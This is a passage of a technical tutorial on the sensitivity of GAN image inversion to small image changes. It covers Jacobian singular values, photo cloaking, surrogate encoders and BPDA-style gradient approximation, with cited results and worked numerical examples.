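A ratio of 20 between the strongest and weakest directions is mild compared with those measured in GANs. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, computed JᵀJ at 100 to 1,000 random codes for each of several GANs. They measured image change with LPIPS, a perceptual distance based on the features of a trained network. The eigenvalues of JᵀJ spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude. These eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values of J, so the singular values differed by factors of roughly 300 to 100,000.

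Wang and Ponce also counted how many directions account for most of the sum of these eigenvalues:

| Generator and latent space | Numbers in the code | Directions for 99% | Directions for 99.999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, clothing | 120 | 17 | 97 |
| BigGAN, objects | 256 | 10 | 224 |
| Progressive GAN, faces | 512 | 57 | 450 |
| StyleGAN2, faces, z | 512 | 7 | 78 |
| StyleGAN2, faces, w | 512 | 153 | 506 |

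In the z space of StyleGAN2, seven directions account for almost all of the effect on the image, and 434 of the 512 together contribute less than 0.001 per cent. By these figures, a typical direction among the 434 changes the image at least 2,500 times less than a typical direction among the top seven. The effect is spread much more evenly across directions in the w space, so an inversion should return steadier codes when it searches in w than in z.

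The pattern depends little on the choice of perceptual distance. When Wang and Ponce repeated the calculation with plain pixel error on three GANs, the matrices correlated with the originals at 0.94 to 0.97.

Odena, Buckman and colleagues had earlier found similar unevenness in small GANs trained on handwritten digits (*Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?*, 2018). JᵀJ was well conditioned at first but quickly became badly conditioned during training. The logarithm of the ratio of its largest to smallest eigenvalue ended up between about 12 and 20. If these are natural logarithms, the largest singular value of J was about 400 to 22,000 times the smallest.

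More recent models show the same decay. *JIVE* (2026) finds that the singular values of two distilled generative models, which imitate slower models in fewer steps, fall off rapidly, and that random perturbations of the latent input generally don't change the final image meaningfully. An exact inverse does not remove the problem. *i-RevNet* (2018) describes a deep network with an explicit inverse, but for one natural image its first 1,000 singular values held 80 per cent of the total energy and its first 10,000 held 97 per cent, so the inverse was still ill-conditioned.

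Training can reduce the spread of singular values. Odena and colleagues penalised the generator whenever a small random step in the code changed the image by too much or too little, and the condition number fell in most runs. *On Noise Injection in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) reports that a measure of poor conditioning on faces was 0.943 for a plain StyleGAN2 and 0.530 for its best version with noise inputs. But Wang and Ponce doubt that StyleGAN2's smoothness penalty can make the singular values more equal, because it acts on random directions, and the image changes by similar amounts along these even when the singular values differ enormously.

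### Latent distance and visible effect

Wang and Ponce also tested the weak directions on people. They showed 185 participants pictures from four GANs, altered along the ten strongest directions, the ten weakest, or random directions outside the strongest group. Only 48.5 per cent reported seeing any change for the weakest directions, compared with 89.8 per cent for the random ones and 93.5 per cent for the strongest, even though the steps along the strongest were 5 to 10 times smaller than the others. A large step along a weak direction therefore often has little visible effect.

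An attacker or defender who maximises latent distance therefore favours the changes that matter least to the picture. The gap between latent distance and visible change is extreme in diffusion models. *SSI-DM* (2026) reports that nearly orthogonal noise vectors can generate almost the same image.

The pseudoinverse also limits how much the reconstruction changes. To first order, changing the image by δ changes the reconstruction by JJ⁺δ. Because JJ⁺ is an orthogonal projection, this change is never larger than δ. Cloaking a photograph with an imperceptible alteration therefore changes its reconstruction by no more than the alteration itself, however far the code moves.

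The reconstructed face can change visibly only if one of the assumptions fails. The photograph may lie outside the generator's range, or the alteration may be large enough to lead the optimiser to a different solution. The loss may also include a perceptual term. The limit then applies to everything the loss measures, including network features, and a small change in pixels can produce a large change in those features.

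Editing a displaced code often works too. Suppose an editor adds a vector n to the recovered code to make the person smile. If the code is off by a vector v along which the image barely changes, G(z + v) is close to G(z). Wang and Ponce argue that the edit still works because G(z + v + n) is also close to G(z + n). This requires the directions that barely change the image to be roughly the same at z and z + n. To check this, Wang and Ponce correlated, on a logarithmic scale, how much the image changes along the same directions at different codes. The average correlation was 0.93 for BigGAN, 0.87 to 0.90 for the w spaces of the StyleGAN models and only 0.62 to 0.73 for their z spaces, so the argument is weaker for a code recovered in z.

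A large latent distance can also indicate a real problem, because a code can reproduce a photograph well and still edit badly. This happened when Abdal and colleagues blended codes from w+. *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* (2023) notes that methods focused on pixel values don't guarantee an editable code. *The Devil is in the Details* (2024) attributes poor editing in large latent spaces to overfitting, which moves the code outside the region StyleGAN normally uses.

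Latent distance is one of four common measures, and they can disagree:

| Measure | What it compares | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | The codes from the original and altered images | Weak directions can add a large distance with little visible effect |
| Reconstruction error | The reconstruction and its target | A good match doesn't guarantee an editable code |
| Identity match | The person in the reconstruction and in the original, as judged by a face-recognition network | The network can make mistakes, and it isn't meant to register expression or background |
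| Success of the edit | The edited pictures obtained from the original and altered images | The result covers only the edits that somebody tried |

Reconstruction error also depends on which image the reconstruction is compared with. In the example above, the reconstruction matches the altered image perfectly but differs from the original by 0.05. A low error against the altered image means only that the optimiser found a code that reproduces that image closely.

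Li and colleagues search for cloaked images that shift the latent code and the image features, but they judge success by a change of identity. That is sensible, because the person in the photograph cares whether strangers can edit her face, not how far the code or features move. Whether the edit succeeds would be an even more direct measure of what matters to her.

Someone who has only the codes can still improve on plain distance by multiplying the shift Δz by J, because the length of JΔz is the predicted size of the change in the picture. In the example, a shift of 0.5 along the weak direction gives a predicted change of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which removes the exaggeration.

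### Recovering known codes

The direct way to test an inversion is to generate an image from a known code, invert the image, and compare the recovered code with the original. In *Precise Recovery of Latent Vectors from Generative Adversarial Networks*, Lipton and Tripathi (2017) did this 1,000 times with a DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN. Its codes consist of 100 numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They minimised pixel error by gradient descent over 100,000 updates.

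Without clipping, 98 per cent of the recovered codes had a mean squared error below 0.0001, which is an error of about 0.01 in a typical number. Standard clipping, which sets any number outside the permitted interval to the nearest limit, raised the share only to 98.4 per cent. In the codes that still failed, some numbers were stuck at −1 or 1. Lipton and Tripathi therefore introduced stochastic clipping, which replaces any number that leaves the interval with a random value from inside it. With this method, all 1,000 codes had an error below 0.0001.

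They then added white noise to the images. The error in the code stayed low and appeared to grow in proportion to the noise, even at a standard deviation of about 40 pixel values on the 0 to 255 scale. The code can be this robust despite the small singular values because random noise spreads evenly over all directions in image space. A 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 directions, and a code of 100 numbers can respond to only 100 of them. About 99 per cent of the noise, measured by squared length, therefore falls outside the range and has no first-order effect on the code. The experiment provides little evidence about changes deliberately aimed along the weakest direction.

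Lipton and Tripathi also inverted one unseen image 1,000 times, and all the runs evidently reached nearly the same code. The recovered codes were on average 0.00005 apart with stochastic clipping and 0.0002 apart without it, compared with 0.0815 for random codes.

Recovery was less precise on a similar GAN. In *Generalized Latent Variable Recovery for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Egan, Zhang and Shen (2018) trained a DCGAN with normally distributed codes on photographs of food, and tried to recover 100 codes. Plain gradient descent recovered only 41 per cent of them with a mean squared error below 0.1, a threshold that all of Lipton and Tripathi's unclipped runs had met. Egan and colleagues blame unlucky starting points, from which parts of the code get stuck in local minima.

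Their best remedy, replacing improbably large numbers with fresh random ones, raised the share to 91 per cent, though only 9 per cent got below 0.0001. They conclude that normally distributed codes are harder to recover, but they also used different images and a fifth as many updates, so the distribution may not be the only reason.

Inversion can recover shifts in the code even when they barely change the image. In *Attributing Image Generative Models using Latent Fingerprints*, Nie, Kim and colleagues (2023) hid a 64-bit key in each generated image by shifting its code along the 64 directions in which codes normally vary least, a stand-in for the directions with the smallest singular values. The shifts barely affected the picture. To read the key, they inverted the image from 20 starting points, with limits on the code's other coordinates, and recovered all 64 bits from 98.3 per cent of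 StyleGAN2 faces. Without the multiple starting points, they recovered all 64 bits from 71.1 per cent.

In their analysis, the worst-case error grows with the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue among the directions that carry the key. The conditions were favourable, however, because the images had not been altered and each hidden number had only two possible values. Choosing between two values is much easier than recovering a number exactly.

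### Photographs outside the range

For a real photograph the residual is not zero, so the second part of the Hessian has to be included again. For example, if the generator's range is a circle of radius R and the code is the angle, a photograph at distance r from the centre gives a sensitivity of 1/r. On the circle, where the reconstruction is exact, this is 1/R. Inside the circle the sensitivity is higher, reaching 2/R halfway to the centre, and outside it is lower. At the centre every point of the circle fits equally well, so the derivative doesn't exist.

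Curvature also changes the limit on the visible effect. When the photograph lies halfway to the centre, a sideways change of 0.01 moves its reconstruction by 0.02. A trained generator's range bends in many directions at once, and the curvature term in the Hessian matters most where the first term, σ², is small. If σ is 0.1, the first term is 0.01, so a curvature term of −0.005 halves the Hessian along that direction and raises the sensitivity from 10 to 20. The same curvature term hardly affects a direction with σ = 2, where the first term is 4.

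Curvature can also shift codes in a consistent direction. White noise averages to zero, so to first order the codes recovered from noisy images should scatter evenly around the true code, but Tripathi, Lipton and Nguyen (2018), in *Correction by Projection*, found a consistent bias. They measured the bias on 400 generated images. Correcting for it improved the reconstructions of those images from 17.1 to 18.0 decibels, and those of a separate set of real photographs from 18.4 to 19.0. Curvature would explain the bias, but so might the clipping of the codes.

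### Early stopping and the starting point

Gradient descent corrects strong directions quickly and weak ones slowly. For a linear generator, after t steps of size η from a fixed start, the sensitivity along a direction with singular value σ is

(1 − (1 − ησ²)ᵗ)/σ

The fraction approaches 1/σ as t grows. *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2023) likewise uses the smallest singular value of JᵀJ as the constant in its convergence condition for a linear generator. With singular values of 2 and 0.1, a step size of 0.1 and the same image change of 0.05, the code moves as follows:

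| Steps | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| 500 | 0.025 | 0.197 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.316 |
| 5,000 | 0.025 | 0.497 |

After ten steps, the strong direction is more sensitive than the weak one. After 500, directions with σ near 0.16 are the most sensitive, and a direction with σ = 0.001 has a sensitivity of 0.05 instead of the 1,000 given by the pseudoinverse. A change to the image along the weakest direction will therefore barely move the code unless whoever inverts the image runs the optimiser for an extremely long time.

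Along such a direction, the code barely moves from its starting value. With σ = 0.001, more than 99.9 per cent of the initial distance remains after 500 steps. Two runs from different random starts can therefore return very different codes for the same photograph, with almost the same reconstruction. If a cloaking experiment uses a fresh random start for each image, part of the latent distance it reports comes from the random starts rather than the cloak.

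Adam treats weak directions differently, because it adjusts the step size for each number in the code separately. This helps most when the weak directions line up with individual numbers. Wang and Ponce rotated the latent space to line them up, and inverted 200 to 300 images per test from four random starts each. The rotation lowered the remaining LPIPS distance from 0.197 to 0.175 for photographs of faces with a progressive GAN, and from 0.189 to 0.162 for ordinary photographs with BigGAN, but raised it from 0.027 to 0.045 for the progressive GAN's own images.

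### When the change is too large

A budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale limits the change to each pixel value, but the changes add up. If all 196,608 values of a 256 by 256 colour image change by 8, the change has a length of 13.9 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. If this change is aligned with a direction where σ = 0.1, it would move the code by 139 according to the pseudoinverse, while a typical StyleGAN code has a length of about 23. This prediction is meaningless because J would have changed many times along the way.

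With a change this large, the optimiser may settle in a different local minimum of the loss. The derivative at the original code cannot be used to predict where that minimum is or how large a change in the image it takes to reach it. The new code may reproduce the same face or a different one, and the only way to find out is to run the inversion.

### Estimating sensitivity in practice

For a code of 512 numbers, an analyst can compute the whole Jacobian, J. A Jacobian-vector product gives the image change for one small step in the code without building J, and 512 such products give all its columns. For a 256 by 256 colour image, J takes about 400 megabytes in 32-bit numbers. Double precision is better for computing the singular values, particularly from JᵀJ, because squaring them can push the smallest below the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic.

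Larger latent spaces require estimates of J's singular values or of JᵀJ. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025) gives a randomised procedure that finds the largest singular values from products with J and Jᵀ, and reports that finite differences are a good substitute when the software can't compute the products with J. *RB-LDC* (2026) draws random vectors u in image space, computes v = Jᵀu by backpropagation, and averages vvᵀ to get an unbiased estimate of JᵀJ.

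Both methods are much better at finding strong directions than weak ones. An average over 100 random vectors has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so any remaining directions look infinitely sensitive. Wang and Ponce note that finding the smallest eigenvalues requires products with the inverse of the matrix, which take far more computation. Taking random steps in the code is no better at revealing weak directions. For a code of 512 numbers, the variance of the response across random directions is only 2/514 of the variance among the eigenvalues, so a generator with hundreds of directions that barely change the image seems to respond almost equally in every direction.

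The Jacobian predicts only what a converged inversion would do after a small change. Testing the actual procedure takes repeated runs:

1. Invert the unchanged image from several starting codes and record how far apart the results are.
2. Invert the changed image from the same starting codes, with the same number of steps, and compare the results pair by pair.
3. Do the same for random changes of equal size.
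4. Halve the original change and check whether the shift in the code also halves.

The number of starts needed depends on the generator. Nie and colleagues used 20. *On Attribution of Deepfakes* (2020), which identifies the GAN behind an image by trying to reconstruct it, found that errors fell with more attempts and then levelled off. If different starts already give widely scattered codes for the unchanged image, a shift of similar size after the change isn't evidence that the code is sensitive to it. If the shift doesn't halve in the last step, the derivative doesn't describe a change of that size.

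Random changes used as a baseline need the same maximum pixel change and total length as the designed change, but even then they are easy to beat. With singular values of 2 and 0.1 and an image of 12,288 values, a random change of length 0.05 moves the code by about 0.0045, roughly 110 times less than a change of the same length along the weak direction. Most of that gap arises because much of the random change falls outside the range of J. Random combinations of the columns of J, scaled to the same length, are a harder baseline because the generator can reproduce them.

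This advice depends on the code being much smaller than the image. *Invertible generative models for inverse problems* (2019) studies Glow, whose code has as many numbers as the image. No part of the noise therefore falls outside Glow's range, and ordinary noise is enough to reach the weak directions. Across 100 test images, random changes to the image moved the code further than natural changes of comparable size, made by moving from the code of one photograph towards that of another.

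## Training an encoder to stand in for the inversion

Backpropagation works through an encoder, so someone who wants the gradient of a slow inversion can train an encoder for the same generator and use the encoder's gradient instead. An encoder used this way is a surrogate encoder. UnGANable calls it a "shadow encoder".

An encoder can stand in for the inversion only to the extent that their gradients agree. It can predict codes almost perfectly and still have a gradient that points in a very different direction from the inversion's.

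### The recipe

The basic recipe has four steps:

1. Draw a random code z and generate the image G(z).
2. Run the encoder on that image to get E(G(z)).
3. Adjust the encoder's weights to bring E(G(z)) closer to z, leaving the generator alone, and repeat with new codes.
4. After training, run the encoder on the image of interest and backpropagate from the code to the pixels.

The generator supplies as many training images as anyone wants, each with a known code, so the recipe needs neither photographs nor inversions.

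Chai, Wulff and Isola (2021), in *Using Latent Space Regression to Analyze and Leverage Compositionality in GANs*, trained encoders this way to study how GANs assemble scenes from parts. For progressive GANs that generate 256-by-256-pixel images, they used 500,000 batches of 16, or 8 million generated images. Training took between two days and about a week on one GPU, depending on the resolution.

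The two trained encoders took 0.02 to 0.03 seconds per image, while four methods that optimised GAN codes without an encoder took 87 to 478 seconds. The encoders' pixel errors were higher, at 0.32 and 0.36, compared with 0.13 to 0.23 for the optimisation methods. The test images were rough collages of unrelated photographs, which no generator could reproduce well. These experiments tested the encoders' codes and reconstructions but not their gradients.

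### Which error to train on

Step 3 of the recipe compares codes. Training can also use the image loss from the first section, which compares x with G(E(x)), and many encoders are trained with both losses. Raj, Li and Bresler (2019), in *GAN-based Projector for Faster Recovery with Convergence Guarantees in Linear Inverse Problems*, add 0.1 times the squared code error to the squared image error. They chose this weight because it worked best in their experiments.

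The choice of loss determines which mistakes matter. Take the generator from the previous section, with singular values of 2 and 0.1, and suppose the predicted code is off by 0.1 along one of the two directions:

| Loss | Error along the strong direction | Error along the weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Image | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| Image plus 0.1 × code | 0.041 | 0.0011 |

An error along the weak direction adds 400 times less to the image loss than an equal error along the strong one. Training on the image loss alone therefore does little to correct the encoder along weak directions, where a fully converged inversion is most sensitive. The code loss weights both errors equally.

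The code loss can train the encoder to predict a wrong code when several codes give the same image. For G(z) = z², the codes 1 and −1 both produce the image 1. If both are equally common in training, the prediction with the lowest mean squared error is their average, 0, which produces the image 0. The image loss is zero for either code, so the encoder can learn to output one of them.

Chai and colleagues compared three versions of their loss on a generator of churches, with parts of the input images hidden:

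| Training loss | Pixel error | Perceptual error |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, perceptual features and code | 0.194 | 0.291 |
| Without the code | 0.194 | 0.305 |
| Without perceptual features | 0.197 | 0.318 |

The code loss thus improved reconstruction slightly, although this loss doesn't compare images. The test didn't include an encoder trained on codes alone, and it measured only reconstructions, so it can't show which loss gives the best codes or gradients.

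Progressive GANs rescale every code to a fixed length before using it. For these models, Chai and colleagues compared only the directions of the codes, which leaves the length of the encoder's output undetermined. Anyone who uses such an encoder as a surrogate should also rescale its output. Otherwise, part of the gradient will change only the length, which has no effect on the image.

The image loss also works on real photographs, because it compares each photograph with its reconstruction and does not need a true code. Zhu and colleagues trained their encoder entirely on photographs with this loss. Their encoder and optimiser therefore minimise the same error, but the training does not require the encoder to return the codes that the optimiser finds.

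### True codes and copied codes

An optimiser does not always recover the code that generated an image. In the two-direction example, a change of 0.05 along the weak direction moves the true code by 0.5, but it moves the code from an optimiser that stops after 500 steps by only 0.197. An encoder that has learned the true codes overstates the optimiser's shift by a factor of about 2.5.

An encoder can learn to predict the code the optimiser finds for an image by training on the optimiser's output. This requires inverting every training image first. At 87 seconds each, 100,000 images take about 100 days on one processor, and the 8 million in the example above would take 22 years. The optimiser should also use a fixed starting code. If it starts from random codes and reaches different results for the same image, the encoder will learn their average, as it did with 1 and −1.

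Copying another party's encoder is much faster. At 0.03 seconds per image, labelling 100,000 images takes 50 minutes, and the copier only needs to submit images and receive codes. The encoder also returns a code for any image, including photographs and deliberately altered images, so the copier can easily collect examples from outside the generator's range.

### Accurate codes with the wrong gradient

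An encoder can predict codes accurately and still have the wrong gradient, even for images the generator can produce. Suppose that E(G(z)) = z + 0.001 sin(1000z). The predicted code is never off by more than 0.001, but its derivative with respect to z varies between 0 and 2 instead of staying at 1, because the error changes quickly from one image to the next.

Outside the range, the gradient can be wrong even if the encoder makes no errors at all on generated images. Consider a generator that turns one number into an image of two pixels, the second of which is always black:

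G(z) = (z, 0)

E(x) = x₁ + 5x₂

On every generated image x₂ is 0, so E returns exactly z, and tests on generated images would show no error. But the gradient of E is (1, 5). A step of length 0.1 along this gradient changes the image by about (0.02, 0.098) and the encoder's output by 0.51. The true code, the code of the nearest image the generator can make, depends only on x₁ and changes by 0.02. A step of the same length along x₁ alone would change the true code by 0.1.

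Values go wrong as well. For a photograph at (0.3, 0.2), the true code is 0.3, but the encoder returns 1.3.

The harm from the bad gradient depends on how the budget limits the change. If each pixel can change by at most 0.1, raising both pixels by 0.1 increases the encoder's output the most. This also moves the true code by the full 0.1, so the bad gradient happens to do no harm. Suppose instead that the generator produces two equal pixels, G(z) = (z, z)/√2. The encoder E(x) = (6x₁ − 4x₂)/√2 is also perfect on every generated image, but following its gradient under the same limit raises the first pixel by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1, which moves the encoder's output by 0.71 and leaves the true code unchanged.

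The general reason is that training on generated images determines only how the encoder responds to changes along the range. If E(G(z)) = z for all codes near the current one, differentiating both sides gives J_E J = I, where J_E is the derivative of the encoder and J is the Jacobian of the generator. The solutions are

J_E = J⁺ + N(I − JJ⁺)

where N can be any matrix of the right size. The factor I − JJ⁺ picks out the part of an image change that is perpendicular to the range. Exact inversion has the derivative J⁺ alone and ignores this part to first order, whereas the encoder can respond to it in any way at all. For a code of 512 numbers and a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, J_E has about 100 million entries, and the condition J_E J = I provides only 262,144 equations.

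Pairs of codes and generated images also contain no information about the optimiser's loss. An optimiser that minimises pixel error and one that compares perceptual features can return the same code for a generated image but respond differently to a change that takes the image outside the generator's range. An encoder trained on the true codes therefore can't learn how the optimiser it replaces would respond to such a change.

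If the real inversion is itself an encoder, it may respond differently from the surrogate to images outside the generator's range. Suppose a stranger inverts photographs with x₁ − 5x₂, and the defender's surrogate is x₁ + 5x₂. The defender's step of length 0.1 moves the stranger's code by 0.47, but in the opposite direction to the one the surrogate predicts. That may be good enough if the defender only wants to move the code far away, but not if the defender wants a particular code.

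### Evidence from classifiers

The two-pixel encoder is an extreme case, but similar gradients occur in classifiers. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves that a function on a smooth surface can be extended to the surrounding space with essentially any derivatives perpendicular to the surface. In the paper's example, a bank uses this to hide how much its scores depend on gender. It scores applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. If taxes are always 0.4 times income, the bank can add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score without changing it for any real applicant. The gradient with respect to gender, income and taxes changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), so gender seems hardly to matter.

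Anders and colleagues build such gradients on purpose, but *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) shows that they can also arise by accident. The paper analyses a classifier with one hidden layer, trained on data that lie in a linear subspace. Each training step changes a hidden unit's weights by a combination of the training inputs, which has no component perpendicular to the subspace. The perpendicular part of the weights therefore keeps its random initial value throughout training.

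They prove that the perpendicular part of the gradient is then very likely to have a length of at least √(kℓ/2md), where k of the m hidden units are active and ℓ of the d input dimensions lie outside the subspace. If half the units are active and nearly all dimensions lie outside, the bound is about 0.5. Under further conditions, a small perpendicular change is enough to flip the label.

The proof covers only flat data and a shallow network. The range of an image generator has fewer dimensions than the image space but is curved, so its images together may span the whole space, and training can then change the weights in every direction. This doesn't determine how the encoder responds, near any particular image, to changes that leave the range.

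*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) tests image classifiers on data that lies on a curved surface. It reports that the classifiers' gradients align with this surface better than chance but far from perfectly, and that the alignment got worse as training went on and the classifiers fitted their labels more closely. An encoder's accuracy on generated images is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its gradient, and more training on the same kind of image may not improve the gradient.

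### Smaller weights, noise and masks

Melamed and colleagues found that starting with smaller weights or penalizing their squared size reduces the perpendicular gradient. In the two-pixel example, the penalty would shrink the 5 to zero, because the training images don't constrain it. Their experiments suggest this may also help in deeper networks.

Another remedy is to train on images outside the range. Raj and colleagues add random noise to each generated image and train the encoder to recover the original code and the clean image. The training data then cover all directions, including the perpendicular ones. In the two-pixel example, if the codes have a variance of 1 and the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of s, the best linear encoder is x₁/(1 + s²), which doesn't depend on the second pixel.

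The noise also weakens responses that the encoder should keep. For a linear generator with normally distributed codes, the best encoder's sensitivity along a direction with singular value σ falls from 1/σ to σ/(σ² + s²):

| Noise level s | Sensitivity for σ = 2 | Sensitivity for σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 9.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.499 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.099 |

Training with heavy noise makes the encoder ignore weak directions as well as off-range changes. The encoder is then a poor match for an optimiser that runs to convergence, but it may be a better match for one that stops early, because an optimiser that stops early also barely moves along weak directions.

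Raj and colleagues also found a trade-off in the amount of noise. With little noise, the encoder and generator together acted almost like the identity function and corrected only images close to the generator's range. With too much noise, running an image through them twice gave a different result from running it through once. Raj and colleagues settled on a standard deviation of 1 for pixel values between −1 and 1, or about 128 on the 0 to 255 scale.

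That is a lot of noise for training a surrogate. On a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, the noise has a length of about 111 on their scale, while a change within a budget of 8 has a length of at most 7. Nearly all the training images are therefore much further from the range than the altered images a surrogate would have to handle. Varying the noise level from image to image, starting at zero, would cover the distances in between.

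Their encoder was meant to speed up the reconstruction of images from incomplete measurements. It took 0.09 to 0.14 seconds per image, compared with 5.8 to 11.2 seconds for an earlier GAN-based method, and its results were more accurate. This is good evidence that training with noise gives useful codes for inputs outside the generator's range. But they only ran the encoder forwards, so the quality of its gradient is unknown.

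Chai and colleagues hid random regions of their training images and gave the encoder an extra input channel marking the hidden pixels. They tested the encoders on collages from six generators. Compared with training on complete images, this training gave the same or lower pixel error for all six generators and output closer to real images, by a standard statistical measure, for five. The encoders also corrected seams and misaligned parts, which were absent from training, so their codes are fairly insensitive to some large changes that take an image outside the generator's range.

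Masking is less certain to fix the response to small changes. It doesn't help in the first two-pixel example, because the second pixel is already zero, so hiding it changes nothing. It can help when several pixels carry the same information, as neighbouring pixels in a photograph often do, because the encoder can't rely on a precise balance between them.

### Training the gradient itself

Training can also target the gradient directly. Anders and colleagues trained networks with a loss that penalised differences from both the desired outputs and a desired gradient. The networks matched both closely on training and test images. Anders and colleagues used this method to give classifiers misleading gradients, but the same loss could train an encoder to approximate the gradient of the real inversion. This would require first computing that gradient for many training images, for instance with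 the implicit formula.

A simpler penalty avoids this work. Among all the matrices that satisfy J_E J = I, the pseudoinverse J⁺ has the smallest sum of squared entries, because

‖J_E‖² = ‖J⁺‖² + ‖N(I − JJ⁺)‖²

A mild penalty on the size of the encoder's derivative therefore pushes that derivative towards J⁺, as long as the codes stay accurate. In the two-pixel example, the sum falls from 26 to 1. Training can estimate ‖J_E‖² by backpropagating random vectors through the encoder, without building the full matrix. If the penalty is too strong, it shrinks the encoder's response along weak directions first, much as noise does.

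Adversarial training works in a similar way. At each step, it finds the small change to an image that causes the largest error and trains the network on the altered image. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, adversarial training with a limit on the length of the change improved the alignment of classifiers' gradients on every task. For an encoder, it is harder to choose the correct code for the altered image, because the original code is right only if the change is perpendicular to the range.

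Anders and colleagues also propose correcting the gradient after training by removing its perpendicular part, which turns (1, 5) into (1, 0). For an encoder that is exact on the range, the result is always J⁺. However, this projection requires solving a system of equations in JᵀJ, which is also the main computation in the implicit formula when the reconstruction is exact, so anyone who can do it has little need for the encoder.

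### Corrections that take more computation

The most direct remedy is to alter generated images slightly, run the real optimiser on them, and train the encoder on the resulting codes. The encoder can then learn how the optimiser responds outside the generator's range, including the effects of its loss and of early stopping. Noise training approximates this with less computation by assuming that the optimiser would return the original code. Neither Raj and colleagues nor Chai and colleagues trained on codes from an optimiser, and at 87 seconds per code the number of examples would be small. A sensible compromise is to train on generated images first and use the optimiser's codes only for the final stage.

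Averaging the gradients of several encoders can also reduce the off-range response. If each encoder's off-range response comes from its own random starting weights, as in the analysis by Melamed and colleagues, the responses are independent and partly cancel. With 25 encoders, an off-range gradient of 5 would shrink to about 1, while the gradient along the range would stay the same. But at two days per encoder, training them takes 50 days on one processor. The cancellation fails if the encoders share a bias, which may come from a common design or training data.

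A search against a fixed group of encoders may also overfit to them, as an attack on a random defence once did. The defence resized and padded a classifier's input at random, and its designers tested it with an attack optimised over a small, fixed set of random patterns. Accuracy on images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly fell only to 32.8 per cent. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to the chosen patterns. When they optimised over the whole distribution of patterns, accuracy fell to zero. The search's result should therefore at least be tested on an encoder that was not used in the search.

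The last option is to retrain the encoder near the current image. Chai and colleagues adapted theirs to a single photograph in 30 training steps, which took less than five seconds. This improved the reconstruction, but fitting one image constrains only the encoder's output at that image, not its gradient there. To improve the gradient, the encoder would also have to train on small variations of the image, with and without off-range changes, each paired with its correct code. A search that moves far from the starting image would have to repeat this training along the way.

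### Using the encoder in one pass or both

A surrogate doesn't have to replace the real inversion completely. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues developed for attacks on classifiers, runs the true function forwards and uses a differentiable stand-in only to compute gradients. For inversion, one step looks like this:

1. Run the real inversion on the current image to get z*.
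2. Compute the gradient of the goal with respect to the code at z*. If the goal is to move the code away from its old value, this is the gradient of the distance between them.
3. Backpropagate that gradient through the encoder to the pixels.
4. Change the image accordingly, within the budget.

*advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019), a software library for such attacks, provides a wrapper that sets this up in one line of code. The user supplies the real function and its substitute, and the library uses the real function's output but backpropagates through the substitute.

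The simpler alternative is to use the encoder in both passes. The search then works with E(x) instead of z*, and the real inversion runs only at the end, if at all.

BPDA leaves errors in the encoder's derivative uncorrected. In the first two-pixel example, both versions take the same step along (1, 5), but BPDA gives the true shift of 0.02, while the two-pass version gives 0.51. Someone using BPDA can see that the step achieved little and try another. In the two-pass version, the search keeps selecting the changes whose effect the encoder overestimates most.

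When the code has many numbers, BPDA can also improve the direction of the step, because the gradient in step 2 depends on the code's actual value. If the optimiser has moved a number below its old value but the encoder puts it above, the two-pass version will push that number the wrong way.

Athalye and colleagues found that the forward pass often had to use the real function. Against PixelDefend, a defence that cleans images with a generative model before classifying them, the attack failed completely when the stand-in was used in both passes. With BPDA, they reduced accuracy to 9 per cent, compared with the 46 per cent that the defence's designers had claimed for the same budget of about 8.

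The second case was thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. The string changes in jumps, so Athalye and colleagues used a smooth ramp for the backward pass. This reduced accuracy to zero, while the designers' own attack had reduced it only to 50 per cent. Using the ramp for the forward pass as well was many times less effective.

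These two cases don't show how much a surrogate encoder would lose. A stand-in for a defence can be as crude as the identity function, and using that in both passes means attacking the classifier without its defence. A trained encoder imitates the inversion much more closely, so using it in both passes may work better here. Athalye and colleagues also used BPDA against Defense-GAN, which itself defends by inversion through optimisation.

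They point out that BPDA can help even when the real gradient exists, because a stand-in's gradient may be more useful. An unrolled optimiser whose gradients explode would be one such case.

### The price of running the real inversion

The main drawback of BPDA is the time it takes to run the inversion at every step. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps for their attacks, and note that BPDA often needs more steps than an exact gradient because each one is slightly wrong. With an optimiser that takes 87 seconds, and an encoder that takes 0.03 seconds forwards and twice that backwards, one image takes:

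| Steps | Real inversion forwards | Encoder in both passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 9 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1 day | 1.5 minutes |
| 10,000 | 10 days | 15 minutes |

If the inversion starts from random codes, a single run may not be representative. Averaging ten runs at every step would extend the 100-step search from 2.4 hours to 24 hours.

A search can save time by using the encoder in both passes for most steps and running the real inversion on, say, every twentieth. That reduces 100 inversions to five, which take about seven minutes. Each inversion also checks the encoder by showing how far the real code has moved compared with the encoder's prediction. In the two-pixel example, the real code moves 0.02 when the encoder predicts 0.51, or about 4 per cent of the predicted distance, which is a clear sign to stop and retrain the encoder.

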